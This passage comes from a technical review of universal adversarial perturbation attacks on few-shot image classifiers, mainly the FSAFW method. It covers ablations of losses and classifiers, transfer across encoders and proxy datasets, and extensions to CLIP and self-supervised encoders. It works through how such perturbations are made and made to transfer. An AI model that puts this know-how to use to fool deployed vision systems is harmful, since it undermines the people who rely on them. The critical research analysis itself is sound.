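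The prototype row differs from the row above it in both classifier and dataset, since it returns to CIFAR-FS, so its 3.3-point gain reflects both changes. The linear heads on CIFAR-FS used the same images and differ only in the classifier. Compared with them, prototypes scored 9.2 points higher on 1-shot tasks and 8.8 points higher on 5-shot tasks. This is the largest gain from any single change in the table.

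### Why prototypes beat a linear head

Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the semantic shift. They argue that when an encoder receives unfamiliar images, its features drift towards those of its base classes. This drift helps the attacker because it brings the proxy images closer to data that the attacker can't get. A linear head fitted to proxy labels corrects the drift and so loses the benefit, whereas prototypes don't correct it.

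Some of this is doubtful, because the encoder is frozen in both versions. Each clean image therefore has the same features in both, and only the error signal reaching the generator differs. Prototypes also depend on proxy labels, which determine which support image a query should match.

The two classifiers are closely related, too. Take a linear head with all its weights at zero and give it one step of gradient descent on a 5-way 1-shot support set. Each class starts with a probability of one fifth, and the step moves the weights of class $k$ in the direction

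$$c_k-\bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is the mean of the five support vectors. A query $q$ then has a score proportional to $c_k^\top q-\bar c^\top q$. The last term is the same for every class, so the head ranks the classes by the inner product of the query with each prototype. A real head starts from random weights and takes more steps, but it has only the same five vectors to learn from.

The remaining difference is that the linear head uses an inner product and the prototypes use a cosine, which may matter a good deal in training. With a linear head, $H$ has no upper limit, so the generator can keep lowering its loss by making the same few mistakes more extreme, without fooling any new queries. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which keeps $H$ between 0.43 and 3.42 in a five-way task and leaves much less room for this.

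If bounded scores are the explanation, prototypes scored by inner product should do about as badly as the linear heads, and linear heads scored by cosine should do about as well as the prototypes. Neither test involves base-class images or changes the labels. The ablation doesn't include either test, so it can't distinguish this explanation from Hu and colleagues' account.

The ablation weakens the idea that the attacker should imitate the user's classifier. A Baseline user fits a linear head to the support set, as the attacker does in the table's linear rows. Yet the attack that imitated this user most closely was nine points worse than the one based on prototypes, which the user doesn't use.

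An attacker who uses prototypes still needs suitable images. With the finished loss, mini-ImageNet images had almost no advantage on 1-shot tasks, with a success rate of 81.63% against 81.56% for CIFAR-FS images, but both rates are near the level of a classifier reduced to chance, which leaves little to gain. Against Baseline++, which resists better, mini-ImageNet images raised the success rate from 58.94% to 68.55%.

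### Are the tasks necessary?

Hu and colleagues also trained generators with six losses that compare features directly, again using the ResNet-12 Baseline model as the victim. They don't print the formulas, so the table describes each loss in its usual form.

| Loss | What it compares | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | Distance between clean and perturbed features | 64.19 | 60.38 |
| Feature scatter | Distance between a whole batch of clean features and the perturbed batch | 75.85 | 72.90 |
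| SimCLR | Similarity to a matching image, relative to the rest of the batch | 77.26 | 74.69 |
| SupCon | The same, with all images of one class as matches | 77.48 | 74.94 |
| InfoNCE | Similarity to a matching image, relative to other images | 77.67 | 75.40 |
| Cosine | Angle between clean and perturbed features | 79.32 | 76.87 |
| FSAFW, finished | Similarity to prototypes in invented tasks | 81.56 | 79.00 |

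MSE and cosine, the worst and best of the six simple losses, both measure how far a perturbed image's features are from those of the clean image, yet their results differ by 15 points. MSE rewards changes in either the length or the direction of the feature vector. But doubling the vector's length also doubles every inner product with the head's weights, so the predicted class stays the same. (A head with constant terms would be slightly affected.) Cosine ignores length, so the generator has to change the direction. PAP rewards large activations regardless of direction, which may be another reason for its weak results.

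FSAFW outperforms all six alternatives, as Hu and colleagues conclude. It beats the cosine loss by 2.2 points on 1-shot tasks, and two thirds of that margin comes from the logarithm and the smoothed labels. Prototypes with the plain loss scored 80.04%, only 0.7 points above the cosine loss, which needs no labels, prototypes or tasks. Both linear versions in the ablation used invented tasks, yet they scored at least 2.5 points below the cosine loss. An attacker with only unlabelled photographs would therefore have done almost as well against this victim.

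This doesn't show that tasks are useless in general. Most of the losses bring the attack's success rate against this victim close to 80%, the level at which a five-way classifier is guessing, so even a much better loss could score only slightly higher. A more resistant victim would give a fairer test. AdvEncoder, which also uses no tasks, trails FSAFW by 5 points against Baseline but by 9 against ANIL and 11 against R2D2, so tasks may contribute more against those two. Testing the cosine loss on them would take little compute and would show whether the tasks themselves make the difference.

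Hu and colleagues conclude that a rough guess at the number of classes and examples per class in the user's task is enough. They varied the number of classes in the invented tasks while keeping one example per class, then varied the number of examples per class while keeping five classes. They tested each pattern on 5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot tasks, and the success rate held up as long as the invented and test tasks did not differ too much in these numbers.

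They plot the results as curves, on axes that run to 35 classes and 40 examples. All the success rates lie between 74% and 82%, a range that includes the usual gap of two or three points between 1-shot and 5-shot tests. This consistency helps an attacker, who can't know how many classes a user will choose. It also makes the number of classes a less likely cause of the original head's poor result, since even the most mismatched prototype tasks gave at least 74%, while the original 64-way head gave 65.07% and 61.73%.

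### Changing the encoder, or doing without images

Two methods from 2025 address similar difficulties for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, vary the victim's weights while they make the pattern. Their method, DM-UAP, solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

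where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss. Here $\theta_i^*$ and $x_i^*$ are the weights and the image, each within a small distance of the original, that make the correct classification easiest. Before every update, the method takes ten small steps to adjust the weights and ten more to adjust the images, both in the classifier's favour. The pattern then has to overcome this strengthened classifier. The allowed distances grow during training, so the early rounds are easier.

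Trained on 500 ImageNet images, DM-UAP raised the fooling rate by about 12% on average over the best earlier method. FSAFW also trains against a changing classifier, but it changes the prototypes and keeps the encoder fixed. The two ideas could be combined by using a prototype classifier for $\mathcal{L}$. This would be most useful against users who fine-tune the encoder, which FSAFW doesn't account for.

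Lee, Song and Son (2025) make a universal perturbation without any photographs in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*. They noticed that an ImageNet classifier assigns different labels to different parts of a universal pattern, as it might to parts of a real picture. Their method, PSP-UAP, therefore adds random noise to the unfinished pattern, cuts out random regions, enlarges them and uses them as training images. It rotates, rescales or shuffles these images, then optimizes the pattern to raise the activations of many layers at once. Its fooling rate averaged 89.95% against five ImageNet classifiers and was 85.65% against ResNet152, a much deeper network from the same family as the few-shot victims' encoders.

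An attacker without photographs has no proxy dataset to choose badly, so the idea suits few-shot attacks. PSP-UAP does use the classifier's output to give more weight to training images that the pattern barely affects. In the published loss, however, this weight stands inside a logarithm:

$$\log\big(w\,\|A\|\big)=\log w+\log\|A\|$$

where $w$ is the weight and $A$ a layer's activations. If training treats $w$ as a constant, it has no effect on the direction of the update, and the method could run on an encoder alone. The greater risk is that PSP-UAP rewards large activations, as PAP does, and so may spend its effort on changes that don't separate the novel classes. Lee and colleagues tested it only on classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did with DM-UAP.

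### Few-shot learning of the pattern itself

Some papers on universal perturbations use "few-shot" or "meta" in a different sense. In *Learning to Generate Image Source-Agnostic Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhao, Ram and colleagues, 2020), the attacker has only a handful of images from which to make a perturbation, and the victim is an ordinary classifier with fixed classes.

A perturbation that works on unknown tasks is hard to make with standard methods. Zhao and colleagues used gradient steps to make 1,000 perturbations for a CIFAR-10 classifier, each from only four images. The perturbations fooled the classifier on all the images used to make them, but on fewer than 30% of new images from the same classes.

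Their remedy borrows the structure of meta-learning. Each training episode $i$ has a small set of seen images, $D_i^{tr}$, and a set of unseen ones, $D_i^{val}$. They look for a starting pattern $\theta$ that becomes effective on unseen images after adjustment on the seen ones:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f_i\big(\theta_i^*(\theta);\,D_i^{val}\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_i^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\theta_i} f_i\big(\theta_i;\,D_i^{tr}\big)$$

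Here $f_i$ is low when the pattern fools the victim. A shared starting pattern only works for images of one size, so they replaced it with a small recurrent network that learns how to update a pattern, one pixel value at a time. They trained this network on attacks against a classifier of handwritten digits, then used it to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. Each test pattern came from four images of two classes. The new patterns fooled the CIFAR-10 classifiers on 50% and 48% of unseen images, compared with 25% for ordinary gradient steps and 42% and 38% for Khrulkov and Oseledets' singular vectors.

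FSAFW also divides its images into support and query sets, but it uses the small support set to create a new classifier, and the pattern has to work against that classifier without adjustment. Zhao and colleagues' method instead uses the support set to adjust the pattern and keeps the victim fixed.

Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, look for a pattern $v$ that needs just one more step on each new image. For two batches of images, $B$ and $B'$, they compute

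$$v'=v+\alpha\,\nabla_v L(f,\,B+v)\qquad\text{and solve}\qquad \max_v\ L(f,\,B'+v')$$

where $L$ is the classification error and $\alpha$ the size of the step. From 100 CIFAR-10 images and under a limit of 8 per pixel value, they made a starting pattern that cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.3% after the extra step. The same step without the starting pattern left accuracy at 41.4%, and a universal pattern with no extra step left it at 45.8%.

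The extra step requires the gradient of the finished classifier for every image. Someone preparing an attack on a few-shot classifier in advance has neither the classifier nor the images, so this kind of pattern would help only an attacker with access to the user's system after it has adapted to the support set.

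## How well does the attack transfer across models, data and tasks?

Hu and colleagues used FSAFW to attack 24 victim models, which combined six few-shot methods with two encoders (ResNet-12 and ResNet-18) and two training sets (mini-ImageNet and tiered-ImageNet). They made patterns for each victim from three proxy datasets and averaged each attack success rate (ASR) over 2,000 five-way tasks. The attack worked to some degree on all 24 models. But they always made the pattern with the victim's own encoder, so these results don't show whether one pattern can fool several models.

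The table gives the 1-shot ASRs, in percent, for the twelve victims trained on mini-ImageNet. "RN" stands for ResNet, and the second half of each heading names the proxy dataset.

| Victim | RN-12, CIFAR-FS | RN-12, mini | RN-12, tiered | RN-18, CIFAR-FS | RN-18, mini | RN-18, tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.56 | 81.63 | 79.68 | 71.55 | 72.32 | 72.11 |
| Baseline++ | 58.94 | 68.55 | 67.51 | 74.67 | 80.01 | 79.45 |
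| ANIL | 77.84 | 78.08 | 77.81 | 72.11 | 76.87 | 76.36 |
| R2D2 | 70.34 | 77.22 | 77.09 | 70.00 | 77.42 | 77.11 |
| ProtoNet | 69.03 | 68.54 | 72.87 | 60.02 | 76.09 | 74.80 |
| DN4 | 73.31 | 74.91 | 75.23 | 67.66 | 69.36 | 73.31 |

With CIFAR-FS as the proxy, which is the realistic case, the attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 58.94% to 81.56%. Both extremes come from ResNet-12 models with a fine-tuned head. Baseline++ has the lowest ASR with ResNet-12 but the highest among the ResNet-18 models, so the low figure doesn't show that the method is robust. ProtoNet's ASR is nine points lower with ResNet-18 than with ResNet-12.

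Li and colleagues, whose library supplied the models, point out that ResNet-12 is the wider of the two networks and the only one that uses DropBlock, which blanks out patches of the features during training. Neither difference can explain much by itself, because switching encoders has opposite effects on Baseline and Baseline++.

Clean accuracy doesn't explain the spread in ASR either. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same twelve combinations of method and encoder scored between 52.70% and 59.52% on clean 1-shot tasks. That is a range of about 7 points, while the ASRs in the CIFAR-FS columns span almost 23. Baseline++ has 6 points more clean error with ResNet-18 than with ResNet-12, which could account for some, but not most, of its 16-point rise in ASR. ProtoNet's clean accuracies differ by only 1.4 points.

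Some of the variation may come from the models' particular weights. Hu and colleagues also attacked versions of ANIL, R2D2, ProtoNet and DN4 trained on episodes with five examples per class instead of one, with the same method, encoder and base classes. With CIFAR-FS as the proxy and ResNet-18 as the encoder, the 1-shot ASR fell from 72.11% to 59.42% against ANIL and rose from 60.02% to 70.11% against ProtoNet. Since changing the training episodes can move the result by more than ten points, a ten-point gap between two methods in the table is weak evidence of a difference between the methods themselves.

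The victims trained on tiered-ImageNet give a rough check on transfer to more distant classes, because that dataset draws its training and test classes from separate broad categories. With CIFAR-FS as the proxy, the twelve tiered-ImageNet victims average an ASR of 71.0% on 1-shot tasks, against 70.6% for the twelve mini-ImageNet victims, although the greater distance would be expected to lower it. This is only mildly encouraging for the attacker, since the tiered-ImageNet encoders also trained on nearly twelve times as many images and are more accurate on clean images.

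### What the base classes add

Making the pattern from the victim's own base classes instead of CIFAR-FS raises the ASR by an average of 4.7 points on 1-shot tasks and 5.7 points on 5-shot tasks across the 24 victims. The ASR rises in 46 of the 48 comparisons, but the size of the gain varies widely. Among victims trained on mini-ImageNet, the 1-shot gain is 0.07 points for Baseline with ResNet-12, 9.61 for Baseline++ with the same encoder, and 16.07 for ProtoNet with ResNet-18. The largest gain is 18.69 points, for Baseline++ with ResNet-12 on tiered-ImageNet's 5-shot tasks.

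These averages suggest that a real attacker, who has no access to the base classes, loses around five points. The attacker may be able to avoid this loss by using similar images. When Hu and colleagues used each ImageNet subset as the proxy for victims trained on the other, the average ASR was slightly higher than with the victim's own base classes, by 0.2 points on 1-shot tasks and 0.3 on 5-shot tasks. So it seems to be enough for the attacker's images to broadly resemble the victim's training images.

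This may be because the encoder responds most typically to ordinary ImageNet photographs, whichever classes they show, or because the low resolution of CIFAR-FS puts it at a disadvantage. The two ImageNet subsets may overlap, which makes both explanations harder to assess.

Bird photographs from CUB would distinguish these possibilities better, because they are sharp and come from outside ImageNet. Hu and colleagues tried them, but only against the three ResNet-12 victims (Baseline, ANIL and ProtoNet) for which images from the mini-ImageNet base classes had almost no advantage over CIFAR-FS. The same test on Baseline++ and R2D2, where that advantage was 9.6 and 6.9 points, would be much more informative.

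### Solved transfer or no room left?

Baseline's gain of 0.07 points could mean that FSAFW has overcome the semantic shift, or only that the CIFAR-FS pattern had already reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

The results mostly look like the second case. The CIFAR-FS pattern already scored at least 76% on 1-shot tasks for six of the 24 victims. Switching to the base classes raised the score by an average of 0.8 points for those six and 6.0 points for the other 18. If transfer were solved in general, those 18 should have gained less. Some of the difference is regression to the mean, since a pattern that scores low on a victim by chance will tend to be followed by one that scores higher, whatever images went into it.

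A few victim models fit neither explanation. The ANIL model with ResNet-18 that trained on five-example episodes had a 1-shot ASR of 59.42% with CIFAR-FS, 60.14% with its own base classes and 60.06% with tiered-ImageNet. These rates are about 20 points below the level for random guessing, and the choice of images barely changes them. Baseline with ResNet-18 is a milder case, at about 72% with all three proxies. Something other than the attacker's choice of images limits the attack on these models, possibly the size limit on the perturbation, the generator's training, or a real difference in how strongly these encoders respond to any universal perturbation.

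The large gains also varied widely between retrained versions of the same model. ProtoNet with ResNet-18 gained 16 points from the base classes when it had trained on one-example episodes, but only 0.3 points when it had trained on five-example episodes. ProtoNet with ResNet-12 lost half a point in the one-example version and gained 7.7 points in the five-example version. R2D2 with ResNet-12 gained 6.9 points in one version and nothing in the other. I would not attach much meaning to the gain for any single victim, though the average over many is probably sound.

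Hu and colleagues report results only for a size limit of 10. Repeating the proxy comparison at a limit of 4 or 6 would be a simple way to settle whether the base classes have an advantage, because no pattern would bring Baseline close to 80% and any advantage would be easier to see.

### The gain over earlier attacks

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues report that FSAFW improves on "the baseline method" by "over 16%". The exact gains are 16.49 points on 1-shot tasks and 17.27 on 5-shot tasks, and the baseline is the first version of FSAFW itself. In the introduction, however, they write that the pattern surpasses "others" by these amounts, which a reader could easily take to mean rival attacks.

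The best competing method in Hu and colleagues' tests was AdvEncoder, which attacks an encoder without labels or tasks. They compared it with FSAFW on the twelve ResNet-12 victim models, with CIFAR-FS as the proxy dataset. FSAFW used AdvEncoder's generator design, so the two methods differ mainly in their losses and in FSAFW's invented tasks. The table gives FSAFW's lead in percentage points.

| Victim | 1-shot, mini | 1-shot, tiered | 5-shot, mini | 5-shot, tiered |
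|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.88 | 0.04 | 4.81 | 0.06 |
| Baseline++ | 1.57 | 0.40 | 8.29 | 1.17 |
| ANIL | 9.33 | 14.44 | 10.97 | 15.71 |
| R2D2 | 11.24 | 5.48 | 10.95 | 6.01 |
| ProtoNet | 2.40 | 16.50 | 0.20 | 17.93 |
| DN4 | 0.46 | 9.61 | 0.16 | 6.36 |

FSAFW beats the best earlier method in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 6.4 points on 1-shot tasks and 6.9 on 5-shot tasks. Six of these leads are under half a point, which is too small to count without repeated runs. FSAFW is the better attack overall, but its typical improvement is less than half of the claimed 16 points.

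FSAFW's lead comes mostly from victim models trained on episodes. On 1-shot tasks, it averages 8.7 points for ANIL, R2D2, ProtoNet and DN4, but 1.7 for Baseline and Baseline++, whose encoders were trained as ordinary classifiers. Both attacks score above 75% against Baseline, which leaves little room for a gap, but this can't explain the small gap for Baseline++, where both score around 60% on 1-shot tasks. Perhaps FSAFW's invented tasks expose weaknesses that episodic training creates in an encoder, but nobody has tested this.

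The other attacks are further behind FSAFW. On the six victims that GAP can attack, FSAFW's 1-shot lead over it ranges from 4.3 to 33.9 points. PAP, which amplifies the first layer's activity, is weaker still. Hu and colleagues tested it with four proxy datasets against Baseline, ANIL and ProtoNet, and FSAFW led by 28 to 37 points on 1-shot tasks. On 5-shot tasks FSAFW led by at least 32 points, except with traffic signs as the proxy against ProtoNet, where it led by 20.5. PAP's score in that case, 49.44%, may be a misprint, because it is 11 points higher than on 1-shot tasks, while PAP's eleven other scores are all lower on 5-shot tasks than on 1-shot tasks.

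### Unfamiliar images for the attacker

GAP's success varied widely in Hu and colleagues' tests with birds (CUB), characters (Omniglot) and traffic signs (GTSRB) as proxy datasets. The same tests included FSAFW and AdvEncoder, and the next table gives their 1-shot ASRs on mini-ImageNet's novel classes, in percent.

| Proxy images | FSAFW, Baseline | FSAFW, ANIL | FSAFW, ProtoNet | AdvEncoder, Baseline | AdvEncoder, ANIL | AdvEncoder, ProtoNet |
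|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 81.56 | 77.84 | 69.03 | 76.68 | 68.51 | 66.63 |
| CUB | 81.17 | 77.83 | 71.22 | 76.57 | 72.86 | 70.80 |
| Omniglot | 76.32 | 77.81 | 67.70 | 74.16 | 47.97 | 54.72 |
| GTSRB | 79.99 | 78.13 | 69.17 | 67.24 | 62.86 | 67.16 |

This is some of the best evidence for FSAFW. Its ASR against ANIL varies by 0.3 points across the four proxies, while AdvEncoder's varies by 25 points. FSAFW's pattern made from ANIL's own base classes scored 78.08%, and an attacker who had only drawings of letters could make one about as harmful to ANIL. AdvEncoder scored 47.97% with the same drawings. ANIL gets 47.23% of queries wrong on clean images in Li and colleagues' tests, so if the ASR counts every error, AdvEncoder's pattern barely raised the error rate.

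FSAFW's scores against ANIL are close to the level for guessing, so they might again be steady only because they have little room to vary. Its scores against ProtoNet are about ten points below that level, and they stay between 67.7% and 71.2% for proxy images as different as birds and alphabets. The choice of proxy therefore seems to matter little for ProtoNet.

It is less clear why drawings work so well. Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 different people, according to *Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* (2019). FSAFW needs proxy classes that the encoder can tell apart, because otherwise the prototypes give the generator no useful signal. Even an encoder that has only seen photographs may be able to tell characters apart well, as the results of the reverse experiment suggest.

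### Unfamiliar images for the user

In the reverse experiment, Hu and colleagues made the patterns from mini-ImageNet's base classes and drew the user's tasks from birds, characters or signs. The victim models were still trained on mini-ImageNet. These are the 1-shot ASRs in percent.

| Test images | Victim | UAN | GAP | AdvEncoder | FSAFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Baseline | 76.82 | 69.70 | 76.21 | 79.22 |
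| CUB | ANIL | 73.75 | 75.08 | 76.82 | 78.09 |
| Omniglot | Baseline | 36.20 | 20.09 | 64.41 | 76.44 |
| Omniglot | ANIL | 56.63 | 25.40 | 66.27 | 69.64 |
| GTSRB | Baseline | 74.86 | 73.30 | 77.18 | 80.29 |
| GTSRB | ANIL | 79.82 | 79.04 | 78.27 | 80.31 |

The older attacks, UAN and GAP, do surprisingly well on birds and signs. Against ANIL on signs, UAN comes within half a point of FSAFW and GAP within 1.3 points. Against Baseline on 5-shot bird tasks, UAN scores 77.42% and FSAFW 77.46%. UAN and GAP failed badly when they used CIFAR-FS images, so they may only have needed images that suit the victim's original head. But these tests also change the images in the user's tasks, and Hu and colleagues report no figure for UAN or GAP with mini-ImageNet as both proxy and test data.

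How strongly these scores support transfer depends on how well the classifiers do on such images without an attack. For birds, Li and colleagues measured this by testing ResNet-12 models trained on mini-ImageNet directly on CUB. The next table lists these models' clean error beside FSAFW's ASR, for 1-shot tasks and patterns made from mini-ImageNet.

| Victim | Clean error, mini-ImageNet | ASR, mini-ImageNet | Clean error, birds | ASR, birds |
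|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.61 | 81.63 | 52.19 | 79.22 |
| ANIL | 47.23 | 78.08 | 64.84 | 78.09 |
| ProtoNet | 42.90 | 68.54 | 55.83 | 71.60 |

ANIL's attack success rates (ASRs) on mini-ImageNet and birds are nearly identical. If ASR means the error rate under attack, however, the perturbation adds 31 points of error on mini-ImageNet and only 13 on birds, because ANIL already misclassifies nearly two-thirds of bird images without it. ProtoNet's ASR is slightly higher on birds, but under the same assumption the perturbation adds 16 points of error there, compared with 26 on mini-ImageNet.

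The normalised drop, which is the share of above-chance accuracy that the attack removes, corrects for this. It falls from 94% to 87% for ANIL, from 69% to 65% for ProtoNet, and from about 104% to 97% for Baseline. So FSAFW does lose a little on birds, which the raw ASR hides for two of the three victims. It's a small loss, and the attack still removes most of what these classifiers can do. (If the ASR is a fooling rate, this correction doesn't apply, although a classifier that is unsure of most birds will also change its mind more easily.)

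Transfer to traffic signs is harder to judge. All four attacks score between 78% and 80.5% against ANIL, which is strange given how much they differ elsewhere. Either they all reduce ANIL to guessing, or ANIL was close to guessing already. Li and colleagues didn't test signs, but on photographs of car models, which are also far from mini-ImageNet, ANIL got only 27.56% right in 1-shot tasks. A pattern with no effect would score 72% there if the ASR counts every error. Signs may well be easier to classify than cars, since their shapes and colours are designed to be told apart. Each victim model's accuracy on clean sign images would show whether it was already close to guessing before the attack.

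Characters give the opposite result, which is also the most informative one. On 5-shot tasks with Baseline, GAP scores 10.14%. As an error rate, this means that the classifier still gets about 90% of the perturbed characters right, so its clean accuracy must be at least that high, unless GAP's pattern improves it. *Meta-learning algorithms for Few-Shot Computer Vision* notes that few-shot methods commonly reach 98% on Omniglot, though those methods train on characters. FSAFW scores 75.04% on the same kind of task, so it cuts accuracy from at least 90% to 25% and removes about 93% of the classifier's above-chance accuracy.

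The conclusion still holds if the ASR is a fooling rate. In that case, GAP's pattern changes one prediction in ten and FSAFW's changes three in four, apparently under the same size limit. GAP's failure shows that a pattern of this size doesn't disrupt the classifier merely by being there, which partly makes up for the missing random-noise control, at least on characters. FSAFW scores highest on traffic signs, but its result on characters is much stronger evidence.

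### What is still untested

Nobody seems to have tested a pattern made on one few-shot encoder against another, though an attacker might well have to rely on such transfer, for example when the user's encoder is private. The literature on ordinary classifiers is mixed. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes universal patterns as transferring strongly to unknown convolutional networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, attributes the main difficulty to differences in the two models' decision boundaries and in how they arrange their features. It rates transfer across domains as the hardest setting because it combines task and semantic shifts. A few-shot attacker without the right encoder would face all of these problems.

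Hu and colleagues have already made patterns for 24 victim models, so testing each pattern on the other 23 would take little compute and no further training. Pairs that share an encoder design and base classes but differ in method, such as Baseline and ProtoNet, would be the natural place to start.

The victim models are also all convolutional networks. Li and colleagues trained few-shot models on Swin-T, a small transformer that uses attention to compare patches of an image. On mini-ImageNet's 1-shot tasks, ProtoNet reached a clean accuracy of 57.23% with Swin-T and 57.10% with ResNet-12. These accuracies are so close that any difference in ASR between the two would be easy to interpret.

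The six methods that Hu and colleagues attacked also don't include the most accurate ones in the library. When Li and colleagues trained the library's methods under mostly shared settings, SKD-GEN0, which also learns to recognise rotated images during pre-training, had the best 1-shot accuracy with ResNet-12 on mini-ImageNet, at 66.40%. R2D2, the most accurate of the six, scored 59.52%. Better features might weaken the attack by leaving queries further from the decision boundaries, or they might respond just as strongly to a common pattern. All of FSAFW's published scores come from five-way tasks, so we don't know how well it works with ten or twenty classes.

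FSAFW aims for any error, and Hu and colleagues don't try to cause a particular one. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* notes that universal patterns can make classifiers with fixed classes give a chosen wrong answer. In few-shot learning, the attacker can't name a target class because the user hasn't chosen the classes yet. The attacker could instead pick a target picture and push every query's features towards its features, hoping that the user's task includes something similar. Lei and colleagues knew of no earlier targeted attack on pre-trained encoders that works without knowledge of the downstream task.

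Hu and colleagues write that the attack "can be used in many vision-based real-world scenarios", since it needs neither the training data nor the user's data. But this doesn't show that the pattern would still work when captured by a camera. In their experiments they add it directly to digital images, and they report no tests with printed patterns, changes of lighting or image compression. Resizing could also weaken the attack. If the attacker adds fine-grained noise to a large photograph and the user's software shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, averaging neighbouring pixels cancels out much of the noise.

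FSAFW also seems to have no published replication, so all of its scores come from one group's experiments. Other researchers could download the same victim models and measure each one's clean accuracy before attacking it.

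## Are classifiers built on large pre-trained encoders exposed too?

Hu and colleagues attacked ResNets with 12 or 18 layers, trained on at most 351 classes. Many people who need a few-shot classifier now start from a larger general-purpose encoder and add a lightweight component. Some of these encoders are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by producing similar feature vectors for two altered copies of the same picture. Another popular choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures to bring each picture's vector close to its caption's vector.

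CLIP can classify pictures without any labelled examples. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "an image of a dog", and the text encoder turns the phrase for class $k$ into a vector $t_k$. The classifier then picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity $D$ to the image's vector:

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_k\ D\big(f_e(x),\,t_k\big)$$

This is zero-shot classification. It works like classification by prototypes, except that a phrase takes the place of the support images.

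A user with a few labelled images can also train a new head on CLIP's image vectors, or use one of two light methods, prompt tuning or an adapter. Prompt tuning replaces the wording of the phrases with learned vectors. An adapter is a small trainable module, so the user trains only a small fraction of the model's parameters. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses both methods to detect attacked images.

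Prompt tuning changes the $t_k$ but not the image encoder, so a universal pattern shifts a query's feature vector by the same amount before and after tuning. A linear head, or an adapter placed after the encoder, also receives the shifted vector. The reasons a pattern can work on novel classes therefore apply here too, but we can't infer from them how far a pattern can move the features of an encoder trained on far more varied data.

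### Self-supervised encoders

Zhou and colleagues tested AdvEncoder, which pushes the features of perturbed images away from those of clean ones, on encoders from fourteen training methods, of which only SupCon uses labels. The encoders were all ResNet-18s from a public library, trained on either CIFAR10 or ImageNet. The attacker made a pattern from one of the same two datasets, with the usual limit of 10. The user then trained a classifier for CIFAR10, STL10, traffic signs (GTSRB) or ImageNet.

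Each encoder was attacked under eight combinations of proxy dataset and task (two datasets and four tasks). The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over these combinations, ranged from 66.88% to 83.02% for encoders trained on ImageNet and from 61.02% to 88.35% for those trained on CIFAR10. The next table shows the results for ImageNet-trained encoders, in percent, averaged over the fourteen methods.

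| User's task | Pattern made from CIFAR10 | Pattern made from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 80.1 | 84.8 |
| STL10 | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| GTSRB | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet | 73.6 | 78.8 |

Making the pattern from the encoder's own training data adds about 6 points on average. This is close to the roughly 5 points that FSAFW gained from using the base classes, although the encoders and the attack differ.

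The gap of over 20 points between CIFAR10 and STL10 is harder to explain. The two datasets share nine of their ten classes, so the number of classes can't account for it. But STL10's pictures are 96 by 96 pixels, while CIFAR10's are 32 by 32. The sharper pictures may be easier to classify, which would leave fewer clean errors and wider margins. An enlarged CIFAR10 picture also has little fine detail to compete with the pattern.

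Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR produce more robust encoders than BYOL, NNCLR and SupCon. But SupCon's encoder had the highest average ASR of the fourteen when trained on CIFAR10 and the lowest when trained on ImageNet, so a user can't choose a safe encoder by its training method alone.

They also compared AdvEncoder with older attacks on six ImageNet-trained encoders, with CIFAR10 as the proxy and STL10 as the task. AdvEncoder scored between 53% and 62%, while the original universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scored between 42% and 49%. The older attacks used a complete ImageNet classifier, which AdvEncoder doesn't need. AdvEncoder beat the best older attack on each encoder by about 6 points on average, with leads ranging from 2.3 points for SimCLR to 14.6 for DINO.

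Most of AdvEncoder's 55.87% attack success rate (ASR) against SimCLR comes from its pattern, not from mistakes the classifier already makes on clean images. NAG, one of the weaker attacks in this comparison, serves as a rough control because it scored only 6.76%. If the ASR counts every error, the classifier must have been right on at least 93% of clean images, unless NAG's pattern improved its accuracy. If the ASR counts changed predictions, errors on clean images don't contribute to it.

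### What a small support set changes

The classifiers in these tests learned from ordinary amounts of labelled data. If a user instead fitted a head to five images per class, the encoder would produce the same perturbed feature vectors, but the decision boundaries would differ. A few-shot head places them less accurately and leaves many queries close to them, which should make predictions easier to change. But a five-way task has fewer classes than any of the four datasets, and so more room between them, which should make predictions harder to change.

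The success rates don't carry over either, because the clean error and the score that indicates complete collapse both depend on the task. Hu and colleagues tested AdvEncoder on few-shot classifiers, but those classifiers' encoders were small ResNets trained with labels.

A test on image retrieval comes closer to few-shot learning. Retrieval compares a query's features with those of stored pictures and returns the most similar ones. No one trains a head, so this resembles classification by prototypes. Zhou and colleagues looked up perturbed pictures among clean ones, using six encoders trained on CIFAR10. Precision among the top ten results fell from 63–81% to 22–25% on STL10, and from 84–94% to 31–46% on traffic signs. These drops show that the perturbation does serious damage even when the classifier only compares features.

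### One pattern for many CLIP encoders

The attacker in all these experiments has the user's encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, drop that assumption. They make one pattern from a pool of public CLIP encoders and test it on nine others. Their limit is 12 instead of 10. With $f_1,\dots,f_k$ for the image encoders in use, the pattern minimises

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} D\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

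averaged over ImageNet pictures. This resembles the plain cosine loss that came within about two points of FSAFW against Baseline, except that it sums over several encoders.

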